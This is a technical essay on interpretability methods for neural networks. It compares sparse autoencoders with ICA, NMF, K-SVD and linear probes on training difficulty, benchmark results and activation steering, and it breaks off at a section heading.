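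Starting b at the centre of the activations removes the constant term immediately. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, a protein model, an SAE with 2,048 latents and a centred start found 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no centring found 73. Centring was not enough for Evo1, a model of genomes, because four directions contain 99% of the variance in its activations and most latents point elsewhere. Whitening the activations, as ICA does in its first stage, fixed this.

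An analyst can compute γ from a sample of activations before training anything. For language models the result will usually be favorable, since Simon and colleagues found settings without dead latents for every language model they tried. Dead latents were more often a problem in protein and image models, and in ESM3 their share ranged from under 20% to over 80% depending on the layer.

### Learning rate and sparsity

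The learning rate sets the size of each training step. If it is too high, the loss can diverge, or latents can die even after a healthy start. If it is too low, training ends before the rarer latents have learned anything. Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents, so quadrupling the number of latents halves that rate. A rate tuned on a small bank can therefore fail on a large one. They searched for good rates on small SAEs and extrapolated to larger ones.

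The L1 coefficient λ is harder to transfer between projects, because its effect depends on details that recipes often omit. As shown earlier, when the loss sums the squared errors over all coordinates, the penalty reduces each coefficient by λ/2, which is a negligible 0.0005 for λ = 0.001. Many programs average the squared errors instead. With 768 dimensions, this divides the error term by 768 but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the same λ reduces each coefficient by 0.384, enough to remove most concepts from an activation of length 1. Rescaling the activations also changes the balance, because the error grows with the square of their length while the penalty grows linearly.

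Analysts therefore have to search for suitable settings. Gong and colleagues tried five learning rates and five L1 coefficients, from 0.00003 to 0.003, which means 25 SAEs for each of their 11 datasets if they tested every combination. Gao and colleagues searched L1 coefficients between 0.0017 and 0.017 for the ReLU SAEs that they compared with TopK. *ConSim*'s value of 0.001 lies inside the first range and below the second, but this is little help in judging whether it was right for DistilBERT.

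Gong and colleagues searched for the settings with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out images. This criterion is reasonable for the learning rate but not for λ, because a weaker penalty almost always allows a lower error, regardless of its effect on the concepts. An analyst should at least compare SAEs with a similar L0. TopK avoids the search for λ, but the analyst still has to find a suitable k.

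### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

In a very large bank, some latents can die even with good starting weights. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with two million latents on GPT-2 Small without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died. A dead latent receives no updates, so it can revive only if the rest of the SAE changes or the training procedure intervenes.

At set intervals, resampling abruptly gives latents that have long been inactive new weights that point towards something the SAE currently reconstructs badly. The analyst has to choose the intervals, the definition of "inactive" and the size of the new weights. If the new weights are too small, the latents may become inactive again, and if they are too large, they can displace latents that were working. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues called resampling "very sensitive to hyperparameter modifications".

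The auxiliary loss intervenes a little at every step. It gives the dead latents a task of their own, which is to rebuild whatever the living latents missed. Let e = x − x̂ be the error of the normal reconstruction. The program takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses their coefficients and atoms to build an estimate ê of that error. Training then minimises

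‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with a small weight α, typically 1/32. Suppose the living latents rebuild (1, 1) as (1, 0.2), which leaves an error of (0, 0.8). A dead latent with the atom (0, 1) and a pre-activation of 0.3 contributes (0, 0.3). A coefficient of 0.8 would fit better, so the auxiliary loss moves the latent's encoder row towards the activation. Its pre-activation rises, and it may eventually win a place among the k largest.

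*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also treats the error e as a fixed target, so that the live latents can't lower the auxiliary loss by leaving errors that are easy for the dead ones to reconstruct.

Resampling may be as effective as the auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues trained baseline ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small with four rounds of resampling each, and these had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs with the auxiliary loss, or fewer. The two groups also differed in activation function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either remedy. The auxiliary loss added about 10% to the computation, but it works without much tuning. The researchers found that its exact settings mattered little, whereas for resampling they tried two intervals in combination with a search over learning rates and penalties. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026)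 adapts the auxiliary loss to transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a network component's output from its input.

The auxiliary loss does little when the average activation is large. Simon and colleagues point out that dead latents' pre-activations pass through a ReLU before entering ê. In the example above, the ReLU would turn a pre-activation of −0.3 into zero, and the latent would again receive no updates. On one layer of ESM3, about 75% of the latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with the auxiliary loss and almost none with a centred start. An analyst who sees many dead latents should therefore check the centring before adjusting the auxiliary loss.

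### Checking the finished bank

Counting dead latents requires a cut-off. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral. Any cut-off will also catch some latents that still work but rarely activate. For example, a concept that occurs on average once in 12 million tokens, roughly as rare as the rarest concepts the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE covered, has a 43% chance of not occurring in 10 million tokens.

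The opposite mistake is to accept latents because they are not dead. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* independently replicated *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind *ConSim*'s recipe, and found no dead latents. But more than half of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder row. On one input, 95% of them were active together. Counting dead latents would have missed this problem, but a histogram of how often each latent is active immediately shows the cluster of rarely active ones.

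A low count does not guarantee better concepts either. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three SAEs with 65,536 latents for an image encoder:

| SAE | Dead latents | Interpretability | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52,965 | 0.162 | 0.228 |
| BatchTopK | 56,899 | 0.158 | 0.226 |
| Matryoshka | 4 | 0.154 | 0.198 |

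The interpretability score measures how well a latent's activity matches a named concept, and the steering score measures how well the latent can push a model's output towards that concept. The two SAEs with more than 80% of their latents dead scored slightly higher on both than the Matryoshka SAE, so choosing the SAE with the fewest dead latents would have meant choosing the one with the lowest average quality. Both scores are averages per latent, so they don't show which SAE covers more concepts, and the Matryoshka SAE had many more live latents to cover them with.

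How SAE types rank by dead latents also depends on the data. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents than BatchTopK SAEs when only about 15 latents were active at a time, even with the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents did fire, but less often than the cut-off required. *SynthSAEBench* attributes the dead latents to training having settled on a poor solution. Adapting the auxiliary loss to the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs reduced the number.

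Reconstruction quality needs a separate check because the usual percentages can overstate it. One common test puts the reconstructions back into the network and measures how much worse it predicts text, compared with replacing the activations with zeros. By that measure, the GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents retained 98.2% of the performance. But zeros damage the predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer a comparison with models trained on less compute. With the same SAE's reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

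A latent's label can be too broad and still score well on an automatic test. One latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" got a high score. The test mostly rewarded labels for including the cases where the latent was active and did little to penalise extra ones. Checking a random sample of the latent's activations, together with similar texts where it is inactive, takes more work but catches this error.

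### What a very large bank costs

The difficulty of training an SAE depends partly on the size of the bank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained theirs on one data-centre graphics card, using 110,000 batches of 4,096 activations. Gao and colleagues had to split their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, into 512 parts. A bank of that size for Llama-3-8B would have about 137 billion weights, roughly 17 times as many as the model itself.

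Larger banks also need more data. The number of training tokens needed before the error stopped improving grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. Ten times as many latents therefore need about 4 to 4.5 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about ten times as much computation if the program computes the full encoder, so total computation rises about 40 to 45 times. The researchers lacked the compute to train their largest SAE until its error stopped improving.

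Training at this scale caused problems that a small run would not reveal, and an analyst with a few thousand latents does not need the following fixes. With GPT-4 activations, training diverged at higher learning rates unless the researchers capped the size of each update. The auxiliary loss was very occasionally undefined, and they set it to zero in those cases to avoid ruining the run. They also wrote special routines that skip inactive latents, because a straightforward program could be ten times slower.

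### What libraries and ready-made SAEs remove

By 2026, analysts no longer had to write their own training program. *INTERPRETO* offers ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and matching-pursuit SAEs through the same interface as k-means, PCA, ICA and NMF, so trying an SAE mostly means choosing a different method. Other libraries cover single steps: NNsight gives access to a network's activations, SAELens and Sparsify train SAEs, Delphi labels latents and SAEBench tests the trained SAEs. According to Poché and colleagues, small concept runs take minutes, while large SAEs can take hours. Their example of a small run is the semi-NMF bank with 20 concepts, so the difference comes partly from the size of the run and partly from the method.

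Using a ready-made SAE avoids the training altogether. Gao and colleagues released theirs for GPT-2 Small, along with their code and a website for browsing the latents, including those of the GPT-4 SAE. Google released the Gemma Scope collection in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. But users must accept someone else's choice of layers, bank sizes, sparsity and training text. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, a downloaded one will probably have that fault.

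A downloaded SAE also fits only the network it was trained on. An SAE for the original DistilBERT, for example, might have missed what the fine-tuned versions in *ConSim* had learned. Analysts who want to explain their own classifier are the most likely to need to train their own SAE, and they often have the least data.

No library provides a way to tell whether the resulting concepts are good. Poché and colleagues warn that when a concept makes no sense, the cause may be the network, the bank or the label, and that there is no reliable way to find out which. Practical knowledge is also concentrated in a few sources. In November 2025, Stevens's page of tips for practitioners, *Training SAEs*, still listed the paper by Gao and colleagues and the Gemma Scope paper as the best references.

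The recipe in *ConSim* was fairly called "difficult to implement", because its penalty had to be set by search and its remedy for dead latents needed careful tuning. Training a bank of a few thousand latents for an ordinary language model is no longer difficult, since the standard recipe has few delicate settings and runs on one graphics card. Training is still difficult for banks with millions of latents, and for networks whose activations are far off-centre or vary in only a few directions. ICA is easier than any of these, with one setting to choose, but its standard form gives at most d atoms.

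## Which concept bank does better in direct tests?

ICA is easier to run than an SAE, but this only helps an analyst if its concepts are about as useful. *ConSim* tested usefulness directly, by checking whether a reader who sees the concepts can predict a classifier's answers. Other studies compare banks by reconstruction error, by whether they recover known objects, and by how well a single atom detects a known concept. No method does best in all these tests.

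### Predicting a classifier's answers

The reader in *ConSim* was a language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, because studies with people are too expensive at this scale. The full test had three phases:

1. The reader received a description of the task and a list of the concepts that mattered most for each class.
2. It saw 20 texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each answer. Some versions of the test skipped this phase.
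3. It guessed the classifier's answers for 20 new texts, without any explanation of them.

The score was the share of guesses that matched the classifier's label. Poché and colleagues chose the texts so that the classifier had misclassified half of them. A reader that ignored the concepts and always gave the correct label would therefore match the classifier only about half the time.

The four datasets were the biographies in ten occupations, two sets of film reviews, and tweets labelled by emotion. The five networks were Llama-3-8B, plus DistilBERT and T5, each with and without the added ReLU that NMF needs. In all, the researchers ran about 24,000 prompts through GPT-4o-mini for around seven dollars.

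A single score is very noisy. With 20 guesses and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. The researchers therefore borrowed a voting rule. They compared two methods only under identical settings, counted how often each had the higher score, and ranked the methods by how many rivals they beat or tied. They also ranked two baselines, one that gave no explanation and one that treated every neuron as a concept:

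| Network | NMF | SAE | ICA | Single neurons | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| DistilBERT | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT with ReLU | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 with ReLU | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Overall, the SAE did no better than ICA. PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation, so their concepts seem to have misled the reader.

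NMF's first place is based entirely on the two networks with the added ReLU. On both, single neurons also ranked above the SAE and ICA, and on DistilBERT they ranked above NMF too. On the unmodified networks, single neurons ranked below the SAE and ICA. The ReLU and the fine-tuning that followed may have made the neurons easier to interpret, which would also help NMF because its atoms are non-negative mixtures of neurons. NMF is therefore a good choice for someone willing to alter the network, but the experiment can't show how well it would do on an unmodified one.

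Although the SAE and ICA tied, their ranks depended on how the concepts were labelled. When the labels were the five words that most strongly activated each concept, ICA ranked second and the SAE third. When concepts were matched to labels proposed by OpenAI's o1 model, the SAE tied for first with NMF and single neurons, and ICA came fourth. The word lists worked better overall, and on half of the datasets o1's labels did worse than no explanation.

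The concept explanations clearly helped GPT-4o-mini only when the class names were replaced with codes such as "Class_0". With real names such as "surgeon", the explanations made no significant difference, probably because the model solved the task without using them. Once the model had the general list of concepts, adding the concepts for individual texts did not seem to help.

NMF also ranked first with two other readers, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the researchers tested these readers only on the networks with the added ReLU, and some of the differences among NMF, single neurons, the SAE and ICA were not significant. Nobody has shown that people would rank the methods in the same order.

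*ConSim* is good evidence about small banks for classifiers, but it used an older SAE design and did not test the over-complete banks that the paper recommends for generation.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

In an example from Poché and colleagues, SVD scored better than NMF on several standard measures, but its concepts were less useful to the reader. One of these measures is reconstruction error, and methods that achieve low error often produce codes that use every atom.

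In their 2023 comparison on image classifiers, Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off. They extracted concepts from the last layer of ResNet50 for ten classes of images, with 16,000 images per class:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coefficients equal to zero |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% |
| k-means | 0.66 | 95% |

NMF's error was only slightly higher than PCA's, although almost half of its coefficients were zero. The researchers recommended NMF as a compromise between PCA and k-means. The comparison had no figures for SAEs, and the banks were small. K-means uses one atom per code, so codes with 95% zeros correspond to a bank of 20 atoms.

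*Archetypal SAE* compares larger banks. Using 2,000 atoms for the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2, with about 90% of the coefficients equal to zero, Fel and colleagues found that SAEs reconstructed much better than two relatives of NMF:

| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 84% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
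| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 |

Convex NMF builds each atom as a weighted average of activations. In three other image models, SAEs again had lower error at the same sparsity, while the older methods gave more consistent results between runs.

The older methods' high agreement may come partly from overlap among their atoms. In semi-NMF's bank, one direction accounted for about 19% of the atoms' total squared length, compared with less than 1% in the TopK SAE's bank. This overlap leaves less of the bank for telling concepts apart, but Fel and colleagues count it as an advantage because it may reveal higher-level concepts. They fitted both older methods by gradient descent with an L1 penalty, so specialised algorithms might reduce the gap in reconstruction.

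### Recovering known objects

*Archetypal SAE* also includes a test with known answers. The researchers made twelve sets of collages, each collage showing four different objects, such as four kinds of gem. They ran the collages through an image model and learned a bank of 9 to 20 atoms, exactly one per object. For each object, they looked for the atom and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the collage.

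On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 77% for k-means, 80% for PCA, 81% for ICA, 81% for a TopK SAE and 83% for semi-NMF. These figures are modest, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine possible objects and 80% with 20. Ordinary SAEs had no clear advantage over the older methods on any of the four image models, but the banks were far from over-complete, so the SAEs could not use their capacity for many atoms.

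The archetypal SAE reached 95%, but its atoms start at cluster centres, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from starting them there.

A second test checked whether the bank contained directions that an image classifier uses. For each class, the researchers found the atom most similar to that class's row of weights in the classifier's last layer. On the ConvNeXt network, the average similarity for a TopK SAE was 0.17 with both 512 and 32,000 atoms. At the largest bank size, a relaxed archetypal SAE reached 0.56. On another network, the TopK SAE's score rose from 0.13 to 0.29 as the bank grew. Adding atoms therefore doesn't reliably bring a bank closer to the directions the classifier uses.

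### Semi-NMF inside language models

Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. Their detection test asked whether an atom responds to new examples of its own label:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of the texts on which the atom was most active.
2. For each description, a language model generated five sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones.
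3. The researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the atom and any token's activation in each sentence, and averaged these values over each group of five.
4. The score was the logarithm of the first average divided by the second.

A score of zero means the atom responds equally to both groups, and a score of 0.69 means it responds twice as strongly to the concept. More than three quarters of the semi-NMF atoms scored above zero. In the main comparison, 100 semi-NMF atoms generally matched or outperformed latents from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. They also outperformed SAEs of the same size trained on the same data.

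This result supports semi-NMF for small banks, but the test scores each atom on its own label, so a large SAE gets no credit for covering thousands of additional concepts. Training an SAE on the small dataset used for semi-NMF also puts it at a disadvantage, because SAEs usually need a lot of data. Shafran and colleagues tested at most 400 atoms and left larger banks to future work. Barez and colleagues likewise describe semi-NMF as competitive in small evaluations, with few systematic comparisons at large scale.

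The number of latents in an SAE can be misleading in MLP layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported so many dead latents there that the remaining ones sometimes no longer formed an over-complete bank. In an SAE with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. Newer training methods produce fewer dead latents, but comparisons should still count the latents in use.

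Semi-NMF also shows which neurons make up a concept. Shafran and colleagues found that the atoms for all seven weekdays share a core group of neurons, and that each atom also has neurons specific to its day. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core group raised the scores of all seven weekday tokens by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the scores of most other days. These results are better evidence that the network uses the concept than a good label would be, though they cover only one family of concepts.

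A small bank can also work for a model that generates text if the question is narrow. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* uses semi-NMF to explain what a model represents about an image when it predicts one chosen token. Its bank needs to cover only the concepts relevant to that token, not everything the model might write.

### K-SVD on an SAE benchmark

K-SVD has had a test with over-complete banks on language models. The test used *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of eight evaluations whose creators had already applied it to more than 200 SAEs. Valentin and colleagues ran six of the evaluations, which measure:

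- how well the network predicts text from the reconstructed activations
- how easily a language model can describe the atoms
- absorption
- how well a few atoms detect a known concept
- how well removing atoms removes a misleading correlation
- how well changing atoms edits one fact about a subject without changing others.

They learned banks of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms, or about two and seven atoms per dimension, from 2.6 million activations of Gemma-2-2B. Each code used 20, 40 or 80 atoms. With 4,096 atoms, K-SVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on every measure except ease of description and one of the detection results. It was generally competitive with newer SAEs, except on ease of description. The larger banks and those for Pythia-160M showed similar trends.

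The strong overlap between K-SVD's atoms may explain the exception. Valentin and colleagues adapted the nested groups of Matryoshka SAEs to K-SVD, which reduced the overlap. The atoms became easier to describe and absorption improved, but text prediction and the removal of misleading correlations got slightly worse.

On images, K-SVD and SAEs were also close. For DINOv2 with 32 active atoms, K-SVD explained 82% of the variance and the SAE 79%. The SAE scored 93% at detecting a known class from one atom, and K-SVD scored 89%.

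A full run with 4,096 atoms, 20 of them active, took about eight minutes. But with the same number of atoms, increasing the active ones from 40 to 80 raised the time per batch from 11 to 338 seconds. The researchers also warn that their algorithm is more complex than an SAE and harder to implement, so it doesn't solve the problem that led *ConSim* to recommend ICA.

Two very different methods reached similar scores, so Valentin and colleagues suggest that both may be close to the best possible result. The scores could also be similar because the benchmark can't distinguish good banks from mediocre ones. Random baselines help test this.

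### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. The concepts were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE's number of latents and L0 matched the data. In one version, all concepts were equally common, and in the other, their frequencies varied widely, as they probably do in language.

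When all 3,200 concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts, and BatchTopK found only three. When some concepts were more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

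Reconstruction error is therefore a poor measure of whether an SAE has found the right concepts. But the low recovery rates may not carry over to real networks, because the test was close to the theoretical limit. The signal recovery theorem described earlier requires at least on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, which is about 102 for this test, and the data had 100. For an SAE with 73,728 latents and 160 active on Gemma-2-2B, the same formula gives about 980, well below the 2,304 dimensions available. Korznikov and colleagues, however, argue that real data would be harder because real concepts are correlated.

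Next, they trained SAEs of that size on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- Frozen atoms: the atoms stay at their random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- Nearly frozen atoms: the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's directions stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the atoms.

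The nearly frozen SAE did almost as well as fully trained SAEs on the usual tests, which suggests that these tests don't measure whether an SAE has learned the right concepts. With 160 active latents, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE. Given a description of one of its latents, a language model correctly predicted whether a text activated that latent 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 50% for guessing.

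However, the nearly frozen atoms can still move far from their random starting directions. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.8 with the start lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it an overlap of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in this space typically overlap by only about 0.02. An atom could therefore learn a large component of a real concept and still satisfy the constraint, so this version's good scores don't show that learning is unnecessary.

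In the stricter and more informative versions, the variance explained fell to 58% with frozen atoms and 60% with a frozen encoder. The fact-editing test involves, for example, making the network place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this test, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for those with frozen atoms and 0.63 for those with a frozen encoder. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity more than 70% of the time.

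The versions differed least in detecting known concepts. With the single best latent, a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.70 both with ordinary training and with frozen atoms, and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right atoms, although learning clearly improves reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

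*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomises the network instead of the SAE, and finds that latents get similar automatic scores either way. This seems to conflict with the forum experiment on Pythia-70M, where a random network gave worse latents, but the forum participant judged them by reading their examples. Even a random network produces similar activations each time a word appears, so a latent can respond to that word and have an accurate description. Automatic scores measure how well the description fits, so the latent can score well even if the network has learned nothing.

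These controls weaken the suggestion that K-SVD and SAEs are both close to the best possible result, because a partly random SAE would also look competitive on some of the shared measures.

### Detecting a concept known in advance

An analyst who wants to detect one concept can train a linear probe instead of using a concept bank. In the first-letter experiment, no SAE latent matched the probes. Training optimises a probe's single direction for the task, while an SAE's atoms have to cover everything in the data.

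A large random bank can produce a passable detector for a concept it does not contain, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that the activations with and without the concept form two equally large clouds in 2,304 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that their centres are 10 apart. A probe along the line between the centres would almost never make a mistake. Among 73,728 random directions, the best has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with that line. Along that direction, the centres are only 0.9 apart, so it classifies about 67% of the activations correctly, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but far worse than the probe.

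Comparisons therefore need both a random bank and a probe. A score of 0.70 for the best latent looks good against guessing, less good against the frozen encoder's 0.65, and poor if a probe's score is nearly perfect. Korznikov and colleagues cite two further studies from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks, and Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that they underperform in practical applications.

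Probes detect known concepts better than SAEs do, which is a good reason not to use an SAE as a detector. But a probe can only find a concept that someone has already labelled, so this result does not refute the case that Peng, Movva and colleagues make for using SAEs in exploration. Testing that case would take an experiment in which the analyst doesn't know the concepts beforehand. PCA, ICA and semi-NMF would be the natural methods to compare SAEs with.

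### The methods side by side

Each method has a different use for which the evidence is strongest. Here d is the number of dimensions of an activation:

| Method | Atom limit | Sparsity of codes | Stability | Cost | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, SVD | d | None | Same atoms on the same data, but often different ones on new data | Very low | Low reconstruction error with few atoms |
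| Standard ICA | d | No fixed number of zeros | Unique answer if the concepts are independent | Low for small banks; some large ones timed out | Small banks for classifiers, without altering the network |
| NMF | No fixed limit, but needs a penalty to learn more than d useful atoms | Moderate | Good across samples of images | A small optimisation per activation, and often changes to the network | Explaining classifiers with non-negative activations |
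| Semi-NMF | No fixed limit; tested with up to 400 atoms on language models | Adjustable with a penalty | High on images, partly because atoms are similar | A small optimisation per activation | Small banks for a narrow question or one MLP layer |
| k-means | One atom per distinct activation | One active atom | Good across samples of images, but can depend on the start | Low | Grouping similar inputs |
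| K-SVD | No fixed limit; tested with up to 16,384 atoms | Chosen directly | Guarantees rest on assumptions that often fail | Minutes for a few thousand atoms, but a complex program | Over-complete banks of moderate size |
| SAE | No fixed limit; trained with tens of millions of latents | Chosen directly or through a penalty | Partial: many latents change between runs | About 12 hours on one data-centre graphics card for 73,728 latents | Large banks for open-ended exploration |
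| Linear probe | One direction per labelled concept | Not applicable | Depends mainly on the labelled examples | Low computation, but needs labels | Detecting a known concept |

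## Does an over-complete bank give better control over what a model generates?

A bank that is poor at detecting concepts could still be good at making a model produce them. Analysts can test this by steering, which means pushing activations along an atom and checking whether the concept appears in the output. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues mention a well-known example from 2024, an Anthropic chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. One example doesn't show how often steering works, or whether a simpler method would work as well.

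### Adding, clamping and removing

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of an atom to the activation:

x′ = x + αd_j

Clamping instead sets the latent's coefficient to a chosen value α, whatever it was before. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow the version of Templeton and colleagues. The program encodes the activation, records the reconstruction error, replaces the coefficient z_j with α, rebuilds the activation and adds the error back. Everything except atom j cancels out, which leaves

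x′ = x + (α − z_j)d_j

Clamping is therefore a form of addition that adds less to tokens that already contain the concept. Setting α to zero removes the concept and has no effect on tokens where the latent is inactive. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses a formula that doesn't add the error back, so the SAE's reconstruction error becomes a second, unintended change to what the network receives.

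Removing a concept can fail if another latent represents it. Suppose an encoder represents the activation (1, 1) using only the "French law" latent, with a value of √2. Setting the "law" latent to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. Setting "French law" to zero removes both the legal and the French content. Absorption can cause the same problem in real SAEs.

### How hard to push

The strength α needs tuning. In one of Arad and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2 continues "She saw a" while the program amplifies a latent for hair. At low strength, the model writes about a woman in the distance without mentioning hair. At a well-chosen strength, it describes a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess. At high strength, it only repeats the word "hair".

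Steering can also make a model ignore the question. When Jørgensen and Hansen clamped a "China" latent in Gemma-2-9B and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. With an "alcohol" latent clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a finished product than in research.

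Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for several steering methods in *AxBench*. With every method, stronger steering made the answers follow the instruction less well. As the strength rose, steering in later layers made the concept steadily more prominent, while steering in earlier layers made it more prominent and then less so. Each concept therefore needs its own search for a good strength.

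### Atoms that detect and atoms that act

A latent's label usually comes from the texts that activate it, which don't show how the latent affects the output. Arad and colleagues measured each latent's input and output roles separately. They multiplied the latent's atom by the model's output matrix and listed the 20 tokens whose scores the atom raises most. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list.

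The output score comes from an intervention. The program gives the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplifies the latent strongly, and finds the listed token that now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, it computes

(1 − r/V)p

and subtracts the same quantity for the unsteered model. When the token ranks near the top, the score is close to its probability. The "hair" latent scored 0.81, so one of its tokens had become by far the most likely next word. Its input score was zero. A latent that detects the word "primary" had the reverse pattern, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

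Latents rarely scored high on both measures. In a sample of 100 latents per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores tended to be high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third. The layer that gives the clearest labels may therefore be a poor place to steer.

A supervised detector can also be a poor steering direction. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to an activation, while unrelated variation moves activations back and forth along (1, 1). The best detector is (1, −1), because its inner product with the unrelated variation is zero. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't change. This is a reason to steer with a latent's atom instead of its encoder row, as Jørgensen and Hansen do.

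### SAEs against prompting and trained directions

Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* to compare steering methods on the same concepts. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B from existing labels for Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote examples of each concept, and the supervised methods trained on 144 texts per concept, half of which contained it.

The researchers then used each method to bring the concept into answers to ten ordinary instructions. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

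| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction to mention the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Adds one direction | 0.239 |
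| SAE | Adds one atom | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds one direction | 0.098 |

Full fine-tuning was tested only on the smaller model, with 20 concepts. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it and uses the result as the steering direction. It needs no training beyond computing these two averages, yet it scored higher than the SAE. The linear probe was among the worst methods in the benchmark at steering, although it was among the best at detecting concepts.

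An answer with no zeros on its three ratings scores at least 1 overall, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of its answers scored zero on the concept, the instruction or fluency. Prompting averaged about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, so more than half of its answers had no zeros.

The test favours SAEs because all the concepts came from SAE labels, so each should have its own latent. But it disadvantages them when a label is wrong, because the judge then scores the output for a concept that the latent doesn't represent, while the supervised methods train on examples of the concept being judged. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas, partly explain the SAEs' poor result. When they instead chose latents by how well each one detected the concept in the training texts, detection improved greatly, but the steering score fell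 slightly, to 0.157.

### Choosing better latents

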